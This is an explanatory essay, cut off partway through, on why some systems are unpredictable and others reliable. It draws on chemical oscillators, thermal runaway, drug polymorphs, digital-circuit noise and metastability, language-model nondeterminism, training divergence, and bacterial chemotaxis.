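Chemists run most reactions by filling a vessel, letting the contents react and then emptying it. Chaos cannot last in such a vessel at fixed temperature and pressure, but it can in a tank continuously fed with fresh chemicals, and experimenters have mapped the conditions under which it does. Chemists' most damaging surprises have had other causes, such as reactions that produced heat faster than the vessel could remove it, unmeasured impurities and previously unknown crystal forms.

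### Chaos in a stirred tank

The Belousov–Zhabotinsky (BZ) reaction is the best-known chemical oscillator. In its usual form, bromate oxidises malonic acid in sulphuric acid with a cerium catalyst, and the solution's colour changes back and forth. Physics Today's *Feedback tames chaotic surface chemistry* explains that a slow reaction uses up a substance that inhibits a faster one. When little of this inhibitor is left, one of the fast reaction's own products makes it accelerate. The fast reaction also triggers production of more inhibitor, which stops it, and the cycle starts again.

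To keep the reaction going indefinitely, experimenters pump fresh chemicals into a stirred tank and let the mixture flow out at the same rate. The concentration Xᵢ of each substance then follows

dXᵢ/dt = gᵢ(X) − r(Xᵢ − Xᵢ⁰)

where gᵢ describes the chemical reactions, r is the flow rate and Xᵢ⁰ is the concentration in the incoming liquid. Swinney (1983), in *Observations of Order and Chaos in Nonlinear Systems*, explains that the mixture approaches equilibrium when the flow is very slow and has no time to react when it is very fast. The interesting behaviour lies in between.

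Schmitz, Graziani and Hudson reported chaotic oscillations in such a tank in 1977. Irregular oscillations alone were weak evidence of chaos, because uneven pumping or poor mixing could also have caused them. In *Observation of a strange attractor* (1983), Roux, Simoyi and Swinney therefore reconstructed the state of the reaction from their measurements. Nearby trajectories separated exponentially on average, and after a disturbance the reaction quickly returned to the same set of states.

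In another test Swinney describes, he and his colleagues plotted one number from each oscillation against the same number from the next. The points fell on a single curve, so each oscillation determined the one after it, as each value of the logistic map determines the next. The tank contained more than 30 chemical species, but its chaos was low-dimensional. Simoyi, Wolf and Swinney (1982), in *One-Dimensional Dynamics in a Multicomponent Chemical Reaction*, found that the time the pattern took to repeat doubled repeatedly before chaos set in, as it also does in the logistic map. The repeat time began at 115 seconds, and they followed it through three doublings.

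In one chaotic state of this reactor, errors doubled about every three minutes. The Lyapunov time was therefore about four and a half minutes, or between two and three oscillations.

The chaos appeared only in certain ranges of flow. In one series of experiments, regular and chaotic states alternated as the average time chemicals spent in the tank rose from about one hour to two. In one regular state a single small oscillation followed each large one, and in the next regular state two did. In a chaotic state further along, either two or three small oscillations followed each large one, unpredictably. Swinney notes that successive states held over comparable ranges, so chaos was not rare in this span. Freire, Field and Gallas (2009), in *Relative abundance and structure of chaotic behavior*, mapped a three-variable model of the reaction with 14 adjustable parameters and found regular and chaotic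 regions arranged in unusual patterns.

Chemists disputed for years whether the irregular oscillations that Hudson's group had studied at high flow rates were also chaotic. Some attributed them to incomplete mixing or to random switching between regular states. *Confirmation of high flow rate chaos in the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction* (1992) reports experiments that reproduced Hudson's whole sequence of regular and chaotic states. The flow rates agreed with his to within a few per cent, and the result did not depend on the stirring rate, the size of the tank, the type of pump or the purity of the chemicals. An operator can therefore use another laboratory's results to learn which flow rates to avoid, although neither laboratory could predict its own oscillations an hour ahead.

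An operator can also control the reaction while staying in the chaotic range. Petrov, Gáspár, Masere and colleagues (1993), in *Controlling chaos in the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction*, held the reaction on a regular cycle by making corrections proportional to the error, a method related to Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's.

### Why a closed flask settles

A closed flask has no supply of fresh chemicals. If its temperature and pressure stay fixed, its Gibbs free energy G (roughly, the energy it has available to do work) can only fall. For a well-mixed dilute solution, the rate of change is

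dG/dt = −RTV Σ (v⁺ − v⁻) ln(v⁺/v⁻)

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature and V the volume. The sum covers every reaction in the flask, and v⁺ and v⁻ are the rates at which each one runs forwards and backwards. If the forward rate is higher, both factors are positive, and if the backward rate is higher, both are negative. Their product is never negative, so G falls until every reaction runs equally fast in both directions.

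This rules out sustained chaos. A chaotic system stays within bounds and keeps returning very close to earlier states. Two nearly identical states have nearly the same free energy, but the flask has lost free energy since the earlier state, so it cannot return to one like it. The same argument rules out a permanent regular oscillation. In the stirred tank, the pumps keep replacing the free energy that the reaction uses up.

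A well-mixed dilute solution also has only one equilibrium for a given set of ingredients, so two flasks with the same contents end up with the same composition, whatever path their reactions take.

The approach to equilibrium can still be complicated. In a closed beaker, the BZ reaction often oscillates for an hour or more, because the concentrations of its intermediates can rise and fall while the mixture's free energy drops. *On the origin of chaos in the BZ reaction* (2011) discusses studies in closed, unstirred vessels, where convection can combine with the reaction to produce chaos. The chaos dies out as the reactants are used up.

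Many reactions stop long before equilibrium, which is a more serious limit for anyone planning a synthesis. Chemists usually want the product that forms fastest, and they collect it before it can turn into anything more stable. For example, hydrogen bromide reacts with butadiene to form two products. At −80°C, about 80% of the mixture is the one that forms faster. At 40°C, the products can turn into each other, and about 80% ends up as the more stable one.

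The free-energy argument does not guarantee that a product set by rates will be reproducible, but such products are usually not very sensitive. The ratio of two competing rates is approximately

exp(ΔΔG‡/RT)

where ΔΔG‡ is the difference between the energy barriers that the two reactions must cross. With a difference of 2 kcal/mol, the favoured product forms about 29 times as fast as the other at 25°C and about 26 times as fast at 35°C. An error of ten degrees hardly matters here.

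### Thermal runaway

The argument also assumes a fixed temperature, but the temperature may change if the reaction releases heat. Warmer chemicals react faster and release more heat, which warms them further. The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out when this gets out of control and reviewed the theory in *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion* (1942).

His model, as Binous and Higgins (2012), in *The Semenov Model*, present it, treats the whole mixture as having one temperature T. The temperature is steady when the heat produced equals the heat removed:

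V Q exp(−E/RT) = hA(T − T₀)

On the left, V is the volume, E the activation energy (the barrier that molecules must cross to react) and Q a constant for the mixture. On the right, A is the area of the wall, h measures how easily heat passes through it and T₀ is the temperature of the coolant. The left side rises exponentially with temperature, while the right side rises linearly. If cooling is good, the two sides balance at a low temperature, and small disturbances die away. If cooling is too weak, they do not balance at any low temperature, and the mixture keeps heating until it runs out of ingredients or the vessel bursts. Novozhilov (2018) notes that in this basic theory the critical point depends only on the balance between the reaction's self-acceleration and the loss of heat.

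At that point the two sides are equal and rise equally steeply, which gives

T − T₀ = RT²/E

For an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol and a coolant at 27°C, a mixture can settle at most about 8 degrees above its coolant and remain stable. It can settle 5 degrees above but not 10, because at 10 a small rise in temperature would add more heat than the coolant could take away.

On 19 December 2007 a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, with the force of about 635 kg of TNT. The explosion killed four people and injured 32. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the company was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive, which began with a reaction between molten sodium and an organic compound in a solvent. Operators heated the mixture to about 149°C, let the reaction warm it further and began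 cooling at about 182°C. The operator reported a cooling problem at 1:23 p.m., and the reactor burst at 1:33.

The Board concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. The cooling water had no backup, so a single stuck valve or blocked pipe could stop it. In sealed laboratory tests of the company's recipe, the sodium began to react with the solvent above 199°C. This second reaction raised the temperature by 1,300°C a minute and burst the test cells. The owners probably did not know about it, though it started only 17°C above the temperature at which cooling normally began.

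One of the owners had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, which never went above 193°C and never needed cooling. The production reactor held about 9,300 litres. Heat production grows with volume but heat removal grows with wall area, so a vessel of the same shape with 9,300 times the volume has only about a twenty-first as much wall area per litre. Three of the first ten production batches heated up unexpectedly, but the company changed the recipe after each batch and kept producing. It later made its batches a third larger, with no recorded analysis of the risk.

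The safety disc meant to release excess pressure opened at about 28 bar. According to the Board, a disc of any size set at that pressure would probably not have prevented the disaster once the second reaction began. The existing disc would probably have prevented it by opening at about 5 bar, because some of the ingredients would then have boiled off and carried away the heat of the first reaction.

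This was a repeatable threshold instability, since the Board's laboratory produced the violent reaction from the ordinary recipe by leaving out the cooling. A small-scale test at higher temperatures would have revealed the danger. Runaways are common enough to justify such tests. The Board had earlier counted 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. These killed 108 people, and the Board attributed 35% of the accidents to runaway reactions.

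### How often published syntheses repeat

The journal *Organic Syntheses* publishes a procedure only after a member of its editorial board has repeated it in their own laboratory. In *Reproducibility in Chemical Research* (2016), Bergman and Danheiser reported that the journal had rejected about 7.5% of submissions since 2010 because the checkers could not match the reported yield or selectivity. From 1982 to 2005, the share was about 12%. Procedures in other journals probably fail more often, because authors who submit to *Organic Syntheses* write unusually detailed instructions, knowing that someone will check their work.

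Small failure rates add up in a long synthesis. If each step had a 7.5% chance of failing independently, a ten-step route would work exactly as written only 46% of the time. But a chemist who notices a failure can usually adjust the conditions and try again, so most failures delay the project without ending it.

Several famous failures came from traces of metal. In the 1980s chemists found that a reaction of chromium chloride worked with some batches of the chemical and not with others. The batches that worked contained a little nickel, which catalyzed the reaction, and chemists now add it on purpose. In 2003 Leadbeater and Marco reported a way to join carbon atoms without the palladium catalyst usually needed. Two years later Leadbeater's group traced the result to about 50 parts per billion of palladium in the sodium carbonate they had used. Buchwald and Bolm (2009), in *On the Role of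 Metal Contaminants in Catalyses with FeCl₃*, reported that traces of copper could account for some reactions that chemists had credited to iron.

Yields can be very sensitive to trace impurities, but an impurity is a fixed error, like a flaw in a thin shell, and a chemist who has identified it can then control it. Identifying it is difficult because it is among the many substances that nobody thought to measure.

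Robots can remove some of the variation between chemists. In *Universal chemical programming language for robotic synthesis repeatability*, Rauschen, Guy and colleagues (2024) wrote procedures as computer code and ran them on different robots in Glasgow and Vancouver. They tested reactions they had already worked out, including seven steps that produced three final compounds, and the robots consistently made the expected products.

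Making new materials is harder to automate, partly because the machine must also recognise what it has made. In 2023 the developers of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that many of the products were known compounds in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random. Repeating the same synthesis and analysis exactly would not reveal this kind of error, however many times it was done.

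### How a crystal starts

A solution is supersaturated when it contains more of a substance than it can hold at equilibrium. The surplus can stay dissolved for a long time, because a crystal has to begin as a tiny cluster of molecules, and tiny clusters tend to dissolve again. In a cluster of radius ρ, the molecules inside have a lower free energy than in solution, but the surface has a higher one:

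ΔG = 4πρ²γ − (4πρ³/3v) kT ln S

Here γ is the surface energy per unit area, v the volume of one molecule, k Boltzmann's constant and S the supersaturation, which is the concentration divided by the equilibrium value. For small clusters the surface term is larger, so growth raises the free energy. Beyond a critical radius, growth lowers it and the crystal grows by itself. The peak in between is the barrier

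ΔG* = 16πγ³v²/[3(kT ln S)²]

and the rate at which new crystals form in each unit of volume is

J = A exp(−ΔG*/kT)

where A depends mainly on how often molecules join a cluster.

Consider a medium-sized organic molecule with a volume of 0.3 cubic nanometres and a surface energy of 0.01 joules per square metre, at 25°C. At a supersaturation of 2, the critical cluster contains about 130 molecules. Suppose that the first crystal then takes a year to appear on average. If A stays the same, the formula gives these waits at other supersaturations:

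| Supersaturation | Average wait for the first crystal |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 43 million years |
| 2.0 | 1 year |
| 2.2 | 19 minutes |
| 2.5 | 0.14 seconds |

A 10% increase in concentration thus shortens the wait for crystals from a year to less than half an hour. The theory is also sensitive to its constants. A 10% higher surface energy would make crystals form about three million times more slowly at a supersaturation of 2, and chemists rarely know surface energies that accurately. In practice, crystals usually start on dust, scratches or the vessel wall, which lower the energy barrier to forming them. Predicted rates can therefore be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

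A chemist who knew the exact rate J at which crystals nucleate per unit volume still could not predict when a particular solution would crystallise. The chance that no crystal has formed in a volume V after time t is exp(−JVt). If the average wait is one hour, about 5% of identical vials will still be clear after three hours. Doubling the volume halves the average wait, so a crystal form that almost never appears in a small flask may appear in a production tank.

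A seed, which is a small crystal of the same substance, avoids the barrier altogether because it is already larger than the critical size.

### Ritonavir

Many substances can pack into more than one kind of crystal. These forms, called polymorphs, can differ in melting point and solubility. At a given temperature and pressure, the most stable form is also the least soluble. The others can last for years if the barrier to change is high enough.

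Ritonavir is an HIV drug that Abbott Laboratories began selling in 1996. The body absorbs the solid drug poorly, so Abbott's capsules contained it dissolved in a mixture based on alcohol and water. Abbott knew of only one crystal form, now called Form I, and the solution was dilute enough for Form I to stay dissolved. The company made about 240 batches without trouble.

In 1998 some ritonavir capsules failed a routine test of how well they dissolved. Abbott's chemists found that a new crystal, Form II, had come out of the solution (Bauer, Spanton and colleagues, 2001, *Ritonavir*). Form II was only about a quarter as soluble as Form I in such mixtures, so the capsules had been heavily supersaturated with respect to a form that nobody knew existed. The first crystal of Form II is hard to produce because part of the molecule has to twist into an unusual shape. Bauer and colleagues suggested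 that a breakdown product of the drug, with a shape similar to the twisted molecule, had served as a template.

Form II soon turned up throughout the production line, and the plant could no longer make Form I reliably. It then appeared at a factory in Italy after staff who had worked with it visited. Nobody proved that they had carried seed crystals there, but very little material would have been enough. A millionth of a gram of ritonavir contains about 800 trillion molecules, enough for 800 million crystals of a million molecules each.

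Abbott withdrew the capsules, and patients had to take an unpleasant-tasting liquid instead. In 1999 the company introduced a new capsule that had to be refrigerated, and in 2010 a tablet that did not. *Dealing with the Impact of Ritonavir Polymorphs on the Late Stages of Bulk Drug Process Development* (Chemburkar, Bauer and colleagues, 2000) reports that Abbott's chemists could make Form I again by controlling the conditions carefully and adding plenty of Form I seed crystals.

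More than two decades later, two groups independently found another polymorph, Form III, by crystallising the drug from a melt instead of a solution. Yao, Henry and Zhang described it in *Ritonavir Form III: A New Polymorph After 24 Years*. By then ritonavir was one of the most closely studied examples of polymorphism.

### A rare event that perpetuates itself

Before ritonavir, Dunitz and Bernstein (1995) had collected similar cases in *Disappearing Polymorphs*. Chemists had made a crystal form easily until a more stable one appeared, and then could not make the first again. One example was a form of a sugar derivative from the 1940s that melted at about 58°C. Laboratories later began to get a form that melted at about 85°C, and the old form became very hard to make wherever the new one had been. Dunitz and Bernstein attributed these losses to seeds of the more stable form, and argued that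 chemists can always recover a lost form if they find the right conditions.

*Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein, 2015) covers ritonavir and several other drugs, including rotigotine, a treatment for Parkinson's disease sold as a skin patch. In 2008 a new form began to crystallise in the patches, and the manufacturer withdrew them from the US market until 2012.

These cases resemble chaos in that a microscopic event changed what a factory produced. The motion of the molecules in the solution is itself chaotic, and it probably determines when a cluster first grows past the critical size. But a chaotic system keeps amplifying small differences, and the factory did so only once. After the first crystal of Form II had formed, almost any disturbance led to more Form II, so errors shrank, as they do for the marble once it has rolled off its ridge.

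The appearance of Form II is therefore better described as a rare random event, a threshold instability that produces crystals which seed more of the same form. Averaging over many batches helps little. A rate of one new form per thousand batches may be accurate, but a company has only one production line, and the first seed changes every later batch. Restoration also works against the company, because the stable state is the unwanted form.

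But a planner doesn't need to know when the event will happen. If Abbott had known that a less soluble form existed, it could have designed a capsule that worked with that form and avoided the crisis.

### Predicting crystal structures

Crystal structure prediction tries to find such forms by calculation. A program starts from a diagram of the molecule, generates many thousands of possible packings and ranks them by energy. The most stable form should have the lowest free energy.

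The energies have to be very accurate. A fourfold difference in solubility corresponds to an energy difference of RT ln 4, or about 0.8 kcal/mol, and many pairs of polymorphs differ by less than that. In *Static and lattice vibrational energy differences between polymorphs*, Nyman and Day (2015) calculated that more than half of the pairs they studied differed by less than 2 kJ/mol, or about 0.5 kcal/mol.

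The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre tests these methods by asking research groups to predict structures that chemists have determined but not yet published. Its seventh blind test, whose results appeared in 2024, covered seven systems, including a small agricultural chemical, a flexible drug candidate with several polymorphs, a salt and a copper compound. Many groups found the observed structures of the agricultural chemical, but few succeeded with the more complex targets. Two groups correctly predicted that a crystal would be disordered, which no group had done in earlier tests. In a separate ranking exercise, methods based on quantum mechanics generally placed the observed structures among the most stable.

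Prediction can warn a company that a more stable crystal form may exist, at least for molecules that are not too large or flexible. Neumann and van de Streek (2018), in *How many ritonavir cases are there still out there?*, examined commercial predictions for 41 drug compounds. They concluded that chemists have not yet observed the most stable form of 15% to 45% of small-molecule drugs on the market. The estimate relies on the calculated energies being right, and it comes from specialists who sell such predictions.

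The calculations do not show whether a predicted form will ever appear, in which solvent or after how long. Most of the low-energy structures on a typical list have never appeared in a laboratory. Some may be errors in the calculation, and others may be real forms with a high energy barrier to forming the first crystal. A company can try to make the most worrying predicted forms by varying the solvent and temperature, or by seeding with crystals of a similar molecule, and can test any it makes before the drug goes on sale. A form it fails to make may still appear later, as Form II did after two years of production.

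## Digital circuits and the programs they run

A digital circuit represents each 0 or 1 by a voltage, and every wire picks up some electrical noise. A long calculation passes through many gates, the small circuits that combine bits, and the noise would soon ruin the answer if it built up along the way. Each gate prevents this by turning a slightly wrong voltage back into a nearly standard one, a process called restoration. Individual bits are therefore extremely reliable, but a program can still turn one changed bit into a completely different output.

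### How a gate removes noise

Four voltages determine how much noise a gate tolerates. It must emit a 0 at V_OL or lower and a 1 at V_OH or higher. It must read any input up to V_IL as a 0 and any input from V_IH upwards as a 1. MIT's *Recap* defines the noise margins as

low margin = V_IL − V_OL

high margin = V_OH − V_IH

For TTL, a long-established family of chips, Fiveable's *noise margin* gives V_OL = 0.4, V_IL = 0.8, V_IH = 2.0 and V_OH = 2.4 volts, so both margins are 0.4 volts. If a gate emits a 0 at 0.4 volts and the wire adds 0.3 volts of noise, the next gate receives 0.7 volts, which still counts as a 0. If that gate passes the bit on, it removes the noise by emitting 0.4 volts or less.

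A gate can do this only if it amplifies over part of its input range. As a TTL gate's input rises from 0.8 to 2.0 volts, its output has to change by at least 2.0 volts, about 1.7 times the change in the input. MIT's *The digital abstraction* notes that a device whose gain never exceeds 1 cannot have noise margins. The amplification happens in the middle of the range, which valid signals cross quickly. Near the standard voltages, the output barely responds to the input, so errors shrink.

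Newer chips use lower voltages and tolerate less noise in absolute terms. CMOSedu's *Please comment on the definition of VOH and VOL for the inverter* gives noise margins of 0.43 and 0.285 volts for a gate with a 1-volt supply.

### A thousand gates and a thousand amplifiers

In a chain of a thousand analogue amplifiers, each meant to pass its input on unchanged, every amplifier passes on noise along with the signal. If each stage adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 millivolts, the noise grows as the square root of the number of stages and reaches about 316 millivolts. Small errors in the amplifiers themselves do more damage. If each one amplifies by 0.1% too much, the signal grows to 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times its original size. In a chain of a thousand gates with the same task and the same noise at each stage, each gate removes the noise before the next wire adds more,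 so the noise reaching the thousandth gate is still only 10 millivolts.

The chain of gates fails if the noise at one stage is large enough to change a bit. Later gates then pass on the wrong bit perfectly. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the chance that it exceeds a margin M in the harmful direction is

p = ½ erfc(M/(σ√2)) ≈ [σ/(M√(2π))] exp(−M²/2σ²)

where erfc is the complementary error function. The square in the exponent makes p fall extremely fast. The table applies the formula to a chip with a billion gates that each switch a billion times a second.

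| Margin divided by noise | Chance of an error per operation | Errors on the whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10⁻⁹ | a billion a second |
| 8 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 620 a second |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | one every day and a half |
| 12 | 2 × 10⁻³³ | one in 18 million years |

In the TTL example the margin is 40 times the noise, and the formula gives a probability of about 10⁻³⁴⁹. The exact figure is not reliable, because real disturbances, such as a dip in the power supply, don't follow a Gaussian curve that far out. But it means that ordinary random noise is not what makes computers fail.

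### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Restoring voltages helps only if the gates work. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann asked what happens if every gate gives the wrong output with some probability ε. Without correction, errors accumulate. If ε is 1%, a bit that passes through 100 gates in a row is right only about 57% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

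His remedy was to run three copies of a calculation and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the result of the vote is wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The term 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong, and the rest of the formula accounts for errors in the voting gate. When ε is 1%, repeated votes reduce an error rate of 20% to 11%, then 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1%. The error rate settles just above 1% because the last gate can always fail. If ε is one sixth or more, voting no longer helps and the error rate approaches 50%.

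The condition for a whole machine is stricter. Gates that do the computing receive different inputs and can't vote on them, so errors add up between votes. Von Neumann's construction therefore worked only if ε was below 0.73%. It also roughly tripled the number of gates with each additional step, and by his estimate 160 steps would take more gates than there are electrons in the universe.

Von Neumann found a method that needs fewer components, in which a bundle of N wires carries each bit. The bundle represents a 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on, and a 0 if at most 7% are. After each operation, extra gates restore the bundle by voting among its wires. This works if ε, the chance that a gate fails, is below 1.07%. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that each act every 5 microseconds and fail 0.5% of the time, he calculated that eight hours between errors would require bundles of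 14,000 wires. Bundles 25% larger would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

Later mathematicians found the exact limits for circuits in which each gate feeds only one other. The limit is one sixth for gates with three inputs. Unger (2007) proved in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* that the limit is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, for gates with two inputs, and conjectured that the same limit holds for circuits in general.

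These results assume that gates fail independently. A design mistake or a power cut affects every copy at once, so voting can't correct it. Modern transistors fail so rarely that chip designers don't need von Neumann's bundles, and they use redundancy only where errors are more common.

### Circuits caught between 0 and 1

A flip-flop stores one bit in a loop of two gates, each of which holds the other in place. It reads its input at each tick of the chip's clock. If the input changes at almost exactly that moment, the loop may start close to the balance point between 0 and 1. This is called metastability. The voltage difference V between the two gates then grows from its starting value V₀ as

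V = V₀ exp(t/τ)

where τ is typically tens of picoseconds. The time needed to reach a usable difference V₁ is τ ln(V₁/V₀), the same formula as the prediction horizon of a chaotic system. It has no upper limit, because V₀ can be arbitrarily small. But this is a threshold instability, like the marble on the ridge, and ends once the loop has settled.

According to Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, the chance that a metastable flip-flop is still undecided after a time t is exp(−t/τ). Designers therefore make the circuit wait. They add a second flip-flop, which reads the first one a clock cycle later. The mean time between failures is

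MTBF = exp(S/τ)/(T_W F_C F_D)

where S is the waiting time, F_C the clock frequency, F_D the rate at which the input changes and T_W the short window around each tick in which a change causes trouble. In one of Ginosar's examples, a flip-flop becomes metastable two million times a second. With τ at 10 picoseconds and a wait of one nanosecond, it nevertheless fails only once in 4 × 10²⁹ years.

The same exponential makes failures frequent when designers allow too little time for a circuit to settle. Ginosar describes a chip at low voltage and high temperature, where τ is 100 picoseconds. Even if the input changes only a thousand times a second, the formula gives a failure about every two minutes. Adding a third flip-flop lengthens the interval to about a month, and a fourth lengthens it to about 1,700 years. Ginosar also describes a spacecraft that passed a year of tests without a glitch until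 a metastability failure turned on too many units at once and burned out its power supply, fortunately before launch.

Chips still need this protection wherever parts with different clocks exchange data, as Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 1)* (2026) explains. Smaller transistors have not solved the problem. Beer and Ginosar's *Supply Voltage and Temperature Variations in Synchronization Circuits* reports measurements showing shorter times between failures in chips with features of 65 nanometres and below.

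### Flipped bits

Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that strikes a chip can release enough charge to flip a stored bit. The on-chip memory of older processors typically had on the order of 1,000 flips per megabit in a billion hours. At that rate, a chip with 100 megabits would have one flip about every 14 months, and a data centre with 10,000 such chips would have one an hour. Airliners fly where there are a few hundred times as many neutrons as at sea level.

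Error-correcting memory typically stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which let it correct any single wrong bit and detect any two. Gács (1986) points out that information decays wherever a computer stores it, and that the machine must actively maintain it. Large computers do this by regularly reading and correcting their whole memory, so a second bit is unlikely to flip in the same 64 before the first is corrected.

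### Processors that miscalculate

A manufacturing defect can make a processor produce wrong answers without crashing, which engineers call silent data corruption. Signal restoration doesn't correct the error, because the faulty circuit outputs a valid 0 where there should be a 1.

Google's engineers drew attention to the problem in 2021. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported a few faulty cores (a core is one of the independent calculating units in a processor) per several thousand machines, and Facebook, now Meta, had found a similar rate. One of Facebook's cores calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, which made a program lose files. A core at Google encrypted data wrongly in such a way that only the same core could decrypt it, according to Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?*

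In 2023 Alibaba published a study of more than a million processors, of which about 3.6 in 10,000 were faulty. A company that installed 10,000 such processors without testing them would have a 97% chance of getting at least one faulty chip. Chipmakers have not yet fixed the problem. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that defective chips of every type in data centres pass factory tests at least ten times more often than industry targets allow. It calls for better ways to find these chips once they are in use. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have joined Google and Meta in studying the problem.

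Operators can run test programs at intervals, or repeat important calculations on another core and compare the results. Repeating a calculation on the same core may only reproduce the mistake.

### One changed bit in a program

The effect of a wrong bit depends on what the program does with it. In a photograph, it may change the shade of one pixel. In a Belgian election in 2003, a computer in Schaerbeek gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. That number is 2¹², which is what changing one particular bit in the count from 0 to 1 would add. Investigators suspected a random bit flip but could not prove it.

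Cryptographers design some programs to be as sensitive as possible to changes in their input. A hash function such as SHA-256 repeatedly mixes the bits of a file of any length to produce a 256-bit hash. Changing one bit of the file gives each bit of the hash about an even chance of changing, so usually between 112 and 144 of them do. People use hashes to check downloads because even the smallest error in a copy gives an obviously different hash.

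Hashing is as sensitive to small changes in its input as a chaotic system, although it stops after a fixed number of steps. Anyone with the exact file can still compute its hash quickly, and every working computer will give the same answer. A file's bits, unlike the state of the weather, can be known exactly, so there is no starting error to grow.

A chaotic formula on a computer also repeats its results exactly, as long as the program rounds in the same way each time. The expressions 4x(1 − x) and 4x − 4x² are algebraically equal, and both describe the logistic map at r = 4, but in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic their results can differ by about one part in 10¹⁶. Errors double at each step, so the two versions disagree completely after about 50 steps.

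### Why a language model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. Users can set it to always choose the most probable one. Identical prompts should then give identical answers, but they often don't.

In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced this to the order in which computers add numbers, which can change the result because of rounding. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the computer rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰ to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, they added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different sums.

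The order in which a server adds numbers can change with the number of requests it receives. The server handles several users' prompts in one batch, and when the batch is small, the software may split each sum among more of the graphics processor's cores to keep them busy. The answer to one person's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the cores finish at unpredictable times, but repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gave exactly the same result.

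Horace He's team asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Rounding differences usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. The model then continues from a different text. Because responses diverge only when rounding changes the top token, they can stay identical for a long time first.

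The team then rewrote the three operations responsible so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the team had not yet done much to speed up the new code.

### Training runs that diverge

Training is also sensitive to tiny changes. It adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) over many steps, each of which starts from the result of the last. In 2021 Summers and Dinneen showed that changing a single bit in one starting weight of an image classifier led to very different final weights. The trained networks differed about as much as if they had started from different random weights.

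Overall performance differs much less between training runs. Keller Jordan reported in 2023 that the scores of standard image classifiers on one set of test images varied noticeably between runs, but that most of this variation came from the limited number of images. The classifiers' accuracy on the whole population of such images hardly varied. Training resembles molecular dynamics in that its path is unpredictable but its average results are repeatable.

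Models with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in particular skills. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same task, starting from the same pretrained weights, and reported in 2020 that accuracy on ordinary test questions ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They also tested each copy on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. A developer who needs that skill has to test the finished model for it.

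Small numerical errors can also ruin a run if they all push in a harmful direction. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another adjusts the model to make well-rewarded answers more likely. If the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer, so the second program learns from answers sampled from a slightly different model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, this mismatch made the model's reward collapse partway through training. The reward did not collapse when the team corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs agree to the last bit.

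## Gene networks and the development of embryos

Many genes carry the instructions for proteins that switch other genes on or off, so an animal's genes form a network with thousands of parts. Large systems with randomly chosen interactions are usually chaotic. Yet embryos of one species develop into nearly identical bodies, even when they grow at different temperatures and differ in many of their genes. In 1942 the British biologist Conrad Waddington named this reliability canalization. He later compared a developing cell to a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. If a small push sends the ball up the side of its valley, it rolls back. Canalization is thus a kind of restoration, as in digital circuits, but cells achieve it by several mechanisms.

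### How a bacterium returns to its resting state

Biologists understand one such mechanism especially well, in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. It finds food by tumbling less often while the nutrient concentration is rising. To detect a further rise, it must return to its usual tumbling rate once the concentration stops changing, whatever the new concentration is.

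Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme whose activity A sets the rate of tumbling. Nutrients that bind to the receptors lower A, and small chemical tags on the receptors (methyl groups) raise it. A protein named CheR adds tags at a constant rate a. Another, CheB, removes them only from active receptors, at a rate bA. In this simplified picture, the number of tags m changes as

dm/dt = a − bA

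When nutrients rise, A falls at once and the cell tumbles less. CheB then removes fewer tags while CheR keeps adding them, so the number of tags, m, grows and pushes A back up until it reaches a/b, which does not depend on the nutrient concentration. Engineers call this integral feedback because the number of tags depends on the sum of all past differences between A and its resting value.

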